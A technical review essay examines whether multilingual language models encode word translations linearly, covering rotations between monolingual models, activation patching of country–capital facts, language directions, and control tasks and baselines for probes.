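Zhou and colleagues separated the languages further by using the Goldfish models, small transformers that are each trained on text in a single language. The models in their main experiments each have 125 million parameters, 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, and they share no vocabulary, weights or training text. The nine languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese.

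A supposedly monolingual corpus can contain foreign text, so Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each corpus. It labelled at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora as English. This check would miss single English words inside a French line, but the low rate makes it unlikely that the models learned much from translated passages.

They first tested whether the models arrange sentences in similar ways. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among English sentences in one model with the pattern among their translations in another. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either set of vectors doesn't change it. At the last layer, it averaged 0.78 for matching sentences from one collection and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences of one language. It was higher for languages with similar syntax and increased with the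 amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups, with roughly a billion parameters each, gave similar values of 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted the maps on 80% of the roughly 5,000 translated sentences they had for each pair of languages, and tested them on the rest. They represented each sentence as one vector, an average of its hidden states that gives more weight to later tokens. The table shows the averages over all language pairs at the last layer. In the harder test, the candidates also included the sentences used for fitting.

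| Map | Precision at 1 | Precision at 1, harder test | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Network, 768 hidden units | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |

The rotation worked even better in the models' middle layers. In the harder test, its precision at 1 reached 0.981 from English to French at layer 8, 0.987 to Russian at layer 6, 0.977 to Chinese at layer 8 and 0.922 to Arabic at layer 8.

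These scores are for whole sentences. A sentence contains many clues to its identity, such as its topic and the names in it, and it has to be distinguished from only a few thousand others. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words in context, the alignment measure averaged 0.36, compared with 0.76 for sentences. They didn't test how often a rotation finds the right word, but it would probably do much worse than it does with sentences.

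### Why the flexible maps did worse

Zhou and colleagues' main explanation is that the maps were fitted to minimise squared distance but tested on retrieval, which depends on which candidate lies in the closest direction. An affine map can reduce the distance by stretching some directions and squeezing others, but unlike a rotation, this changes the angles between sentence vectors.

In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the errors that remain after the rotation. From English to French at layer 8, these errors spread over the equivalent of 246 directions, while the French vectors effectively use only 67. About 73% of the squared error lies outside the 50 directions in which the French vectors are largest. They conclude that the errors contain no simple structure for a more flexible map to fit.

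That is hard to reconcile with the affine map's squared error, which is 36% lower than the rotation's on test sentences. There was structure for the affine map to fit, but fitting it didn't help with retrieval. The mismatch between objective and test is therefore the better explanation, although Zhou and colleagues call it a hypothesis and didn't test it. Fitting all the maps directly for retrieval, as Joulin and colleagues did for word vectors in 2018, would be one way to test it.

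The network's result is even weaker evidence about non-linear structure. The network had a higher squared error than the affine map, although it could have reproduced that map almost exactly. Its training procedure, or the roughly 4,000 sentences it was trained on, must have caused the higher error. Zhou and colleagues also tried only one size of network, and a larger one trained on more data might find non-linear correspondences that this one missed.

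The amount of data clearly mattered in *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), which fitted maps between languages inside eight multilingual models to help the models judge whether claims are true. The score is the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, averaged over seven languages other than English. It was 0.820 without a map. A shift combined with a rotation raised it to 0.853, but an unconstrained linear map lowered it to 0.786.

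Ahmad and colleagues had only 750 pairs of claims to fit a map between vectors of at least 3,072 numbers. They point out that this is too few to determine an unconstrained map well, so the map distorts new vectors. The pairs don't fully determine a rotation either, since a rotation of 3,072-number vectors has about 4.7 million free parameters and the pairs supply only 2.3 million numbers. But a rotation can't stretch or flatten anything, whatever values the undetermined parameters take. A parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how much a map can distort new vectors.

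### Moving a fact between models

Good retrieval shows that two sets of vectors line up, but the receiving model might still be unable to use a rotated vector. Zhou and colleagues tested this with activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another and observes the output.

They used 30 countries and their capitals. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the same sentence in German about Italy. The procedure is:

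1. Save the English model's hidden states at the last token of "France", at every layer.
2. Multiply each one by the rotation for that layer, which Zhou and colleagues had already fitted on whole sentences.
3. Put the results into the German model at the last token of "Italien", from a chosen layer up to the last.
4. Check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than before.

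The rotated English states raised the probability of the new capital in 85% of the 870 combinations of countries. Replacements from the German model itself, which give a rough upper limit, raised it in 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states raised it in about half, and unrotated English states in fewer than half. Across the five target languages, the rotation's success rate ranged from 66% to 85%.

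It's surprising that this works, since the rotations came from averaged sentence vectors and were then applied to single words in a different task. But the measure counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even if the German model still prefers "Rom", so it doesn't establish that the model's prediction flipped, which is how Zhou and colleagues describe the results.

They also chose the starting layer for each language partly by how well the rotation worked at that layer. With a fixed starting layer, the English–German rate was 79.7%. The same rotations also beat the random vectors on six other kinds of fact, but the margins were clear only on the larger sets.

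The experiment also didn't test a rotated vector for a third country. If inserting "Spain" raised the probability of "Paris" as often as inserting "France" did, the patch would only be weakening the original answer. Random vectors can't rule this out, because they don't represent any country. The experiment is good evidence that a rotated state affects the German model in an organised way, but weaker evidence that the state carries one particular fact.

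### Where the correspondence comes from

The English and French Goldfish models can't have learned from text that pairs "nose" with "nez", apart from any traces the audit missed. Yet a single rotation at layer 8 matches about 98% of the test sentences with their translations. The rotation works because the models arranged their sentences in similar ways and the parallel sentences supplied the information needed to align the two arrangements. The arrangements are presumably similar because people write about much the same things in both languages.

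The map worked on new sentences, so it hadn't simply memorised its training sentences. But its success doesn't show that either model holds translation pairs. Kohli and colleagues describe methods that line up two sets of word vectors without a dictionary of known pairs and still do well for many languages.

The same reasoning applies to multilingual BERT. Even if it had learned English and French as separately as two Goldfish models, but in one set of weights, a learned map could still translate between its vectors. A high score from either a linear or a non-linear map would therefore not show that the model had linked the two languages.

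The identity map recovers fewer translations than a fitted map, but it gives the clearest evidence of a link inside the model because it has nothing to fit. Between separate Goldfish models, it finds the right sentence 0.2% of the time, which is close to guessing. In multilingual BERT's table, the unshifted baseline of Gonen and colleagues reached an acc@100 of 57.5%. Two languages would be unlikely to share coordinates to that extent unless something in joint training, such as the strings they have in common, had tied them together.

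### Language directions in newer models

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied shifts in three more recent open models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They covered four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they collected translations that are single tokens in both languages, subtracted one word's output embedding from the other's, and averaged the differences. Apart from a final rescaling, this average is the best-fitting shift between the two sets of words.

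Marinov and colleagues measured angles in a way that adjusts for how the output embeddings are spread out. In place of the ordinary dot product of two vectors a and b, they used

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings over the whole vocabulary. This stops the few directions in which all words vary strongly from dominating the result.

They then checked whether each translation pair follows the general direction for its two languages, computed from the other pairs. For most language pairs, the differences between translations clearly pointed in that direction, while the differences between random words averaged around zero along it. The effect was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

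Directions for language pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues caution that this can happen by chance in spaces with many dimensions, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. Some of the overlap comes from spelling conventions. For example, the directions involving German overlap with a direction for capital letters, since German capitalises all its nouns.

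They also added the directions to the models' internal vectors while the models processed text. The odds of a target-language word over its translation rose roughly in step with the amount added. At the final hidden state, this follows almost directly from how the model scores words. Adding αd to h changes the difference between the scores of a French word and an English one by

α d · (e_French − e_English)

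This is positive whenever the difference between the two output embeddings points along d, which is close to what the earlier check had measured.

The effect on generated text was much smaller. Marinov and colleagues report that control was limited and "highly sensitive to tokenization and context", but give no success rate. A fixed direction favours French words whatever their meaning, as the language bonus does in the shift method's score. Many words also take several tokens, while the directions come only from single-token words. The results show that these models have consistent language directions, but Marinov and colleagues did not test whether the shift finds the correct translation, so the results don't show how many words one could translate this way.

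## What the gap between the template and the linear method shows

Gonen and colleagues hedge their conclusion. They write that the results "suggest" that most of the translation information is not linearly decodable, and that the model "likely" stores it in a non-linear way. They even credit the shift method with recovering "a large portion of it". Still, getting from scores of 0.449 and 0.105 to that conclusion takes four assumptions:

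- The model holds at least as much translation information as the template extracts.
- No linear method would do much better than the shift.
- Both methods start from comparable vectors.
- If the model produces a translation by a non-linear computation, it stores that translation non-linearly.

Only the assumption about the template is correct. The template has no trained parts, so it can't have learned any French from a training dictionary. When the model fills the slot with "nez", the link to "nose" must come from the model, and a better template could only raise the score.

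Later work on a similar model supports this reading. *ProMap* (El Mekki, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned XLM-17, a masked model covering 17 languages, on translation prompts. After training on ten English–French pairs, the model translated an average of 66% of the test words correctly. Ten pairs can't teach a model hundreds of French words, so it must have learned most of the links between English and French words before fine-tuning.

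### A lower bound where the argument needs an upper one

Let A be the highest accuracy that any linear function can reach on unseen words from a given set of vectors. The shift is one such function, so its score gives

A ≥ 0.105

Concluding that linear methods miss most of the translations requires an upper bound on A, such as A ≤ 0.2, and a single method can't establish one, however poorly it performs.

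The shift is also a weak linear method, since it isn't fitted to translation pairs. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) describes a stronger one, a rotation fitted between the embedding tables of BERT models each trained on one language. It translated slightly better than a rotation between fastText vectors for the same words. This shows that a fitted linear map can work well on BERT's context-free vectors, though the result doesn't apply directly to multilingual BERT because the tables came from separate models.

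Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, compared a constant shift with richer linear methods inside a single model, GPT-J. They studied 47 relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the end of the name in some middle layer, and let o be the late hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s by a non-linear function F, which they approximated by an affine one:

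F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Here W is the Jacobian of F, averaged over eight examples. It is a matrix that gives how fast each number in o changes with each number in s. The vector b is the average of F(s) − Ws over the same examples, and β is a constant above 1, because W alone underestimates the changes. They then tested this function on new subjects and counted how often it predicted the same next token as the full model.

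The affine function scored higher than the constant shift on every type of relation, so a low score for a shift is a poor guide to how well other linear functions would score.

Hernandez and colleagues also make a better-supported claim of non-linearity. They tested several linear methods at many layers, using only the 69 companies whose chief executives GPT-J named correctly, and no method matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. But 6% isn't an upper bound on how well a linear method could do, because the fitted methods had only eight examples to work from.

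Fitting a map to the test words themselves might give an upper bound. Peng and Søgaard (2024) tried a similar approach in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, using 4,397 nouns in seven languages and ten newer models. They fitted rotations into English on 3,000 of the nouns, then on all 4,397, and called the score from the full set the ceiling for linear alignment.

A rotation with enough dimensions can match unrelated vectors. The vectors of Llama-2-13B, one of the models studied, have 5,120 numbers. For 4,397 pairs of unrelated random vectors of that size, the best rotation would give partners an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and leave all other pairs near zero, so it would retrieve almost every "translation". Real word vectors vary mainly along fewer directions, which limits this effect, but the ceiling still reflects both real correspondence and memorisation.

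That weakens one of Peng and Søgaard's findings, which sounds close to the 2020 conclusion. They also extracted vectors with a prompt, "Summarize concept [text] in one [lang] word:", and describe these as "less linear" than ordinary word vectors, largely because the prompt vectors had a lower ceiling. But the ceiling could also be lower because the prompt vectors lie along fewer directions, which would limit how much could be memorised when fitting the rotation.

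The practical alternative is to estimate how well linear maps can do on unseen words, by fitting the best available ones on more and more pairs and checking whether their accuracy levels off well below the template's.

### Different vectors

The shift method starts from the context-free vector for "nose", while the template's answer comes from the vector at the masked slot, after 12 layers have combined the word with the name of the language. The two approaches therefore differ in the vector they use as well as in how they get a translation from it.

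When Hernandez and colleagues applied their affine method to the subject's context-free vector instead of its hidden state, it matched the model's answers much less often. Whether a linear function can recover an athlete's sport from a late layer depends on the prompt. When the prompt included the words "plays the sport of", the method worked well from layer 7 to layer 17, then failed abruptly. When they removed those words, so that the answer came straight after the athlete's name, accuracy kept improving in the later layers.

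A constant shift might also do better in the middle layers than in the embedding table. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied XLM-R, a masked model trained on 100 languages. They subtracted each language's mean and compared how the remaining vectors spread out. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was no more than a five-degree rotation, or stretching the axes by a factor of 1.6, would produce. A shift can line up two languages exactly only if their vectors spread out in the same way. Even then it could fail, because "nose" and "nez" could occupy different places within two identical clouds of points.

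### The template's last step is also linear

The model's word scores are an affine function of the final hidden state at the masked slot. So the translation is linearly decodable from that vector with an accuracy of at least 0.449, using a map the model already contains.

This makes the claim "not linearly decodable from mBERT" incomplete. At the masked slot in the last layer, any word that the model predicts is linearly decodable. If each English word were instead represented by a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, any English–French dictionary would be a linear function of these vectors, with one matrix row per word. However, that function couldn't translate words missing from the dictionary. A useful claim must specify the layer and token position and be about unseen words.

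It also has to specify whether each target language may have its own map. Suppose a single function must be linear in the word's vector x and in a vector ℓ for the target language, taken together. It then has the form

f(x, ℓ) = Ax + Bℓ + c

Switching from French to Italian changes only the term Bℓ, so the outputs for the two languages differ by the same vector for every word. The shift method imposes this restriction and also requires A to leave x unchanged. A separate linear map for each language can rotate x differently for French and Italian. If such maps succeeded where the shift failed, one could describe the translations as linearly decodable for each language, but not by one linear function of word and language.

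### Ability and storage

With a trained non-linear probe, the usual worry is that the probe has learned the task itself. The template avoids this because multilingual BERT does all the non-linear computation. For the same reason, the template's success is evidence of what the model can compute, but it doesn't show where or in what form the model stores the word pairs.

The two scores in the 2020 study, 10.5% for the shift method and 0.449 for the template, are compatible with two different hypothetical models. In both, the vectors of translations are loosely similar, enough to give the shift method its score. In the first, a single rotation also turns every English vector into the vector of its French translation, and the layers apply that rotation whenever the sentence mentions French. In the second, the French vectors follow no further pattern, and the layers contain a lookup table of word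 pairs. Both models could score 0.449 with the template, but a learned rotation would translate unseen words almost perfectly in the first and do little better than the shift method in the second.

In the lookup-table model, a non-linear probe on the word vectors wouldn't help with unseen words either. The translations would be in the layers' weights, so it would be misleading to describe them as non-linearly encoded in the vectors.

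A model with a non-linear architecture can still compute something close to linear on the inputs in question. Hernandez and colleagues found that, for 48% of their relations, an affine function reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia, 2025) reports 90% agreement for relations between forms of a word, with similar results across languages and models. One could apply the same method to multilingual BERT by computing how the masked slot's final hidden state changes with the vector for "nose". If an affine approximation reproduced most of the model's answers to the template for new words, then the model's computation on the template would be close to linear for each target language.

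### How large is the gap?

The template's advantage also depends on how one measures it.

| | Shift | Template | Template's hits ÷ shift's hits | Shift's misses ÷ template's misses | Shift's gain over baseline as a share of the template's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acc@1 | 0.105 | 0.449 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 17% |
| acc@10 | 0.463 | 0.703 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 48% |
| acc@100 | 0.737 | 0.845 | 1.15 | 1.7 | 60% |

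At rank 1, the template is right 4.3 times as often as the shift, but at rank 100 it is right only 1.15 times as often. The shift achieves a sixth of the template's improvement over the unshifted baseline at rank 1 and more than half of it at rank 100. On the average log rank, which takes the whole ranking into account, it achieves 48%. The word "most" in the conclusion is therefore accurate for the top answer but not for the top hundred.

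The shift misses between 1.6 and 1.8 times as many words as the template at every cut-off, so the gap doesn't close when measured by misses. None of these ratios measures a share of the information in the model, because that would require a unit of information.

The choice of test words can reverse a comparison between prompting and linear maps. El Mekki and colleagues compared a prompted model with the best linear map between older word vectors, averaging results over 15 language pairs. The prompted model translated 25.4% of the words in a standard test dictionary correctly, and the map translated 49.2%. When the researchers restricted both training and testing to word pairs that the prompted model's vocabulary covers, the prompted model scored 58.0% and the map 47.4%.

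Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023), in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, call the 2020 study's template method "theoretically flawed" because it can't produce words of more than one token. They also call the study's test words "toy" examples and say the method lags far behind traditional ones. Those are fair objections to using the method as a dictionary, though El Mekki and colleagues' results suggest that much of the lag comes from words that the model can't produce as a single token. They aren't direct objections to the claim about linearity, because the shift method can also produce only single tokens.

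### Right meaning, wrong language

The shift method may often find the right meaning but pick a word in the wrong language. Its accuracy rises from 10.5% at rank 1 to 46.3% at rank 10, so the correct translation ranks between second and tenth for more than a third of the test words. The words ranked above it could be English synonyms of the source word or its translations into Spanish and Italian, but they could also be unrelated.

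In XLM-R, a shift leaves many predictions in the wrong language. Chang and colleagues added the difference between two languages' means to the hidden states, one layer at a time. They also set the directions that the target language hardly uses to that language's average. With both changes, the share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the original language still accounted for 21%. (Part of the rest was punctuation and numbers, which they counted separately.)

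The layer also matters. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took text that Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, translated well in one direction and badly in another. They changed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in the bad run and compared the output with the correct translation from the good run. When the good run was into English, adding the average difference between good and bad runs had almost no effect before layer 15. It raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale at layer 15, and by 29.4 points at layer 16. At layer 16, inserting the state from the good run on the same text did no better than inserting one from a different text. The matching text helped more only from layer 17 onward. So a constant vector could switch the language, but the information specific to each text appeared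 one layer later.

One could test how much of the 2020 gap comes from the choice of language by ranking only French words when translating into French. Chang and colleagues define a language's vocabulary as the tokens that occur at least once per million in its text, except those common to nearly all languages, and that definition could be used here. If the restriction raised the shift's score close to the template's, most of the gap would come from the choice of language.

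The unshifted baseline should also be restricted to French candidates. With only those left, the shift's bonus for words that look French can do little to improve the ranking. If the baseline did just as well, all the translation information in the shift's ranking would come from the similarity between "nose" and "nez" in the original table. NorthEuraLex also covers many other languages, so one could further check the unrestricted rankings by counting how often the shift's top answer is a correct translation into a language other than the target.

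### A comparison that could settle it

Peng and Søgaard rightly use the same words for every method, fit a map and test it on unseen words. But they include no non-linear map, so we can't tell whether one would do better. A fuller comparison for multilingual BERT would go as follows.

1. Choose the template on one language pair and report results only on others.
2. Fit the maps on a separate dictionary and exclude every test word from it. The 2020 test set is too small to divide up, since its largest language has 452 pairs and an affine map can fit 769 exactly.
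3. Read the source word's vector from the embedding table, and from each layer in an English sentence that doesn't mention the target language. In the template itself, attention could already have brought information about the translation to the source word's position.
4. From each set of vectors, fit a shift, a rotation, an affine map and a network with one hidden layer, all trained to give the correct word the highest score.
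5. Turn every map's output into words with the model's output embeddings, once with the full vocabulary as candidates and once with only the target language's words.
6. Report each map's accuracy on all the test words, and separately on those that the template translates correctly.

The number of training pairs would be a constraint. XLM-17 has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens for 17 languages, but El Mekki and colleagues found only 2,984 usable training pairs for English–French and 1,086 for Turkish–Russian. Multilingual BERT spreads a smaller vocabulary over 104 languages, so it would probably leave fewer. One would therefore have to repeat the fits with increasing numbers of pairs to check that the scores had levelled off.

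| Result on unseen words | What follows for the vectors tested |
|---|---|
| The affine map comes close to the template | Most of the translations that the template finds are linearly decodable, and the 2020 conclusion is wrong |
| The affine map levels off far below the template, and the network comes close to it | A non-linear function recovers much more than a linear one, as the 2020 conclusion holds |
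| Both level off far below the template | The vectors have no general pattern that these maps can learn, and the later layers probably supply the word pairs |

The answer could differ between layers. For example, an affine map might fail on the embedding table but succeed at layer 8. That would mean the early layers had put the translations into a linear form that the table lacks.

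## Checking whether the probe has learned the task by itself

Unlike the template and shift methods, a fitted map or any other trained probe may succeed because of its own training data. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to show how much a probe can learn on its own. They developed the method for grammar, where the same words recur, and it must be adapted before it can be used for a dictionary.

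### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a language model from before BERT that is built from recurrent layers (LSTMs), which read a sentence one word at a time. Their text was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with hand-marked grammar. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. Give every distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the overall mix stays realistic.
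2. Relabel the corpus. If "run" draws the adjective tag, every "run" becomes an adjective, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train a fresh probe of the same design on these labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract that from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo can't have learned the random tags. To get them right, the probe has to identify each word from its vector, then output the tag it learned for that word. It can only do this for words in its training sentences, so the highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

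Hewitt and Liang built another control for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "The dog barked", for example, "The" depends on "dog". For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Because this task involves pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores two hidden states by h_jᵀAh_i.

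| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Dependencies: real | Dependencies: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, restrained | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
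| One hidden layer, restrained | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, restrained | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(Hewitt and Liang's text gives the unrestrained bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

The network with one hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the network's advantage on real tags may come from its capacity.

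The control accuracy of 71.2% measures how much the linear probe could have memorised, not how much it did. Real tags follow patterns, and the probe may have learned those patterns instead of memorising the tags. The subtraction therefore doesn't show that 71.2 of the probe's 97.2 points came from memorising.

### Restraining the probe

The lower half of the table shows the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high accuracy and high selectivity. For tagging, cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of 39,832 also helped with tagging, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the real dependency task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for dependencies, though only at particular strengths.

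Dropout, which sets random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers to zero during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. With 40% dropout, selectivity fell in three of the four tests on networks, though dropout helped the linear and bilinear probes. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging but improved the networks' selectivity on dependencies.

In the dependency results, a non-linear probe's lead can disappear when the probes are restrained. Without restraints, the network with one hidden layer beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points, but with them it is 0.5 points behind. Only the network with two hidden layers stays ahead, and its selectivity is 3.0. Hewitt and Liang take the networks' higher accuracy as a sign that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about syntax. That may be right, but the only network that keeps its lead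 under restraints is also the probe with the most capacity to memorise.

### Probing an untrained network

Another check keeps the real labels but uses a model that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs trained on four tasks, including translation and language modelling, with untrained LSTMs that had random weights. Their probe was a network with 1,000 hidden units. They also included a baseline that uses no vectors and gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

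| Probe training data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the probe's training data, the untrained network scores within about three points of the best trained one. With 1% of that data, it scores lower than giving each word its usual tag would, while the trained network loses only about two points.

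Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM's hidden states still carry information about nearby words, so a probe given enough examples can memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single hidden state. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so training had made neighbouring words harder to identify even though it made parts of speech easier to identify.

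An untrained network serves as a baseline because it controls for information that a network passes along without having learned anything. If a probe does equally well on vectors from the trained and untrained networks, its accuracy is no evidence that the network learned the property in training. The comparison is most informative when repeated with probe training sets of several sizes, since a large one can hide most of the difference between the two networks.

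### A reversal between two layers

Hewitt and Liang combined the two checks. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second, but selectivity is higher for the second layer. The control scores in this table are accuracy minus selectivity.

| Vectors | Linear: real | Linear: control | Selectivity | Network: real | Network: control | Selectivity |
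|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Word identity helps with tagging, and the control scores suggest that it is easier to recover from the first layer. That layer's 0.6-point lead may therefore come from better access to the word rather than a better representation of its part of speech. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative explanation and don't decide which layer is better. Their table has an exception to their claim that the second layer is more selective for every probe on both tasks. On dependencies, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second.

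Going by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing, since the linear probe does only 0.3 points better on it than on the untrained layer. The control scores are more than 10 points apart, though, so a probe on the second layer has less word identity to fall back on and must be getting its accuracy partly from something else. (The untrained layer here receives ELMo's trained word vectors. It therefore controls for what those vectors supply, and not for training as a whole.)

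### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to using the control task as one. They point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it. The table returns the label that a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. If 4% of test tokens are new words and the most common label is right for 15% of those, the table scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.85 = 96.6%. In real language, the same word can have different labels. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb.

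They also question why probes should be penalised for memorising. Knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, especially word meanings, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise poorly. They think researchers should use whichever probe does best on the real task, because they define probing as estimating mutual information, and how the probe gets its answers doesn't matter for that purpose.

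The lookup table is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the control task is meant to detect probes that solve it by lookup. On real tags, the same table is Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline, which scored 89.9% on the same newspaper corpus. One of Hewitt and Liang's networks got 94.1% on the control task, so a table should do about as well. Its selectivity would then be roughly −4, which would correctly indicate that its tags shouldn't be credited to ELMo.

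The point about ambiguity is stronger. The control gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, so it can't measure how well a probe memorises words together with their neighbours, as Zhang and Bowman's probes seem to have done with untrained vectors. A probe could therefore pass the control and still memorise a lot.

When testing for word knowledge, it matters whether the model or the probe memorised the words. The model can't encode random labels, so the control measures how much the probe can memorise by itself. But a probe that can memorise hasn't necessarily done so on the real task, and a researcher who maximises selectivity may reject a good probe. Selectivity makes more sense as a warning to read alongside accuracy, and Hewitt and Liang accept that one might choose a less selective network for dependencies.

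They also disagree about the errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the network often tagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. They suggest that it was combining separate signs of a plural and of a name, which ELMo itself might not combine. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network makes fewer errors overall, so the linear probe is more misleading. The network's accuracy is 97.3% and the linear probe's is 97.2%, so there is little evidence for either argument.

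### What changes with a dictionary

In running text, a word like "nose" may occur in both the training and the test sentences, but in a dictionary it is a single entry, which goes into one set or the other. Suppose we give every English word a random French "translation" from K candidates and hold some English words out. A held-out word's translation is unrelated to its vector and to the training pairs, so a probe of any size is right with probability 1/K, or 0.1% with 1,000 candidates.

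If the test words are new, memorised pairs can't raise the score. The control then comes out near zero for every probe, and selectivity is just the test accuracy. The control therefore can't measure the probe's capacity, which has to be measured on the training pairs instead.

Here "linear" offers little protection. Put 500 English vectors of 768 numbers in the rows of a matrix X, and any 500 French vectors in the rows of Y. If the English vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then XXᵀ has an inverse and the map

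W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

gives XW = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y. It sends every English word exactly to its assigned French one, and nothing in the derivation requires the assignments to be correct.

The same thing happens with two words in two dimensions. Let the English vectors be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their true translations (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a quarter turn, fits both pairs perfectly. If we swap the translations, the matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0) fits the wrong pairs equally well. Since both fits are perfect, we need a new word to distinguish the maps. The first sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and the second sends it to (1, 0), the opposite direction.

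When a probe is tested on words it wasn't trained on, too much capacity is more likely to lower its score than to raise it, and it lowered the score of Ahmad and colleagues' unconstrained map. So if an unconstrained linear map fails on a small dictionary, one should try penalizing large weights or adding training pairs before concluding that the translations are not linearly decodable.

### Which split and which control to use

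The training and test sets should have no English or French words in common. Separating only the English words isn't enough, because "big" and "large" can both translate as "grand". If "large" is in the training set, a map can get "big" right merely because the two English words have similar vectors. If the vectors come from words in sentences, all occurrences of a word have to go in the same set. Splitting by sentence would put some words in both sets, which would make Hewitt and Liang's original control necessary again.

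The probe may also use regularities that aren't translations. Frequent words could have vectors that differ from those of rare words in both languages, and a map might learn only to send frequent nouns to frequent nouns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so the control probe can learn only how often states at each position succeed. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases.

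For translation, the equivalent is to shuffle the French words within groups of the same part of speech and similar frequency. A map fitted on these pairs can still learn that common nouns go with common nouns, so its score on new words will be above chance if that regularity helps. The full procedure would be:

1. Split the dictionary so that no English or French word occurs in both halves, and set aside pairs with identical spelling.
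2. Fit the map on the training half and record its accuracy on both halves.
3. Shuffle all the training pairs and fit again. The accuracy on the shuffled training pairs measures capacity. The accuracy on the test pairs should be near chance, and if it isn't, the split leaks or the map is favouring a few popular words.
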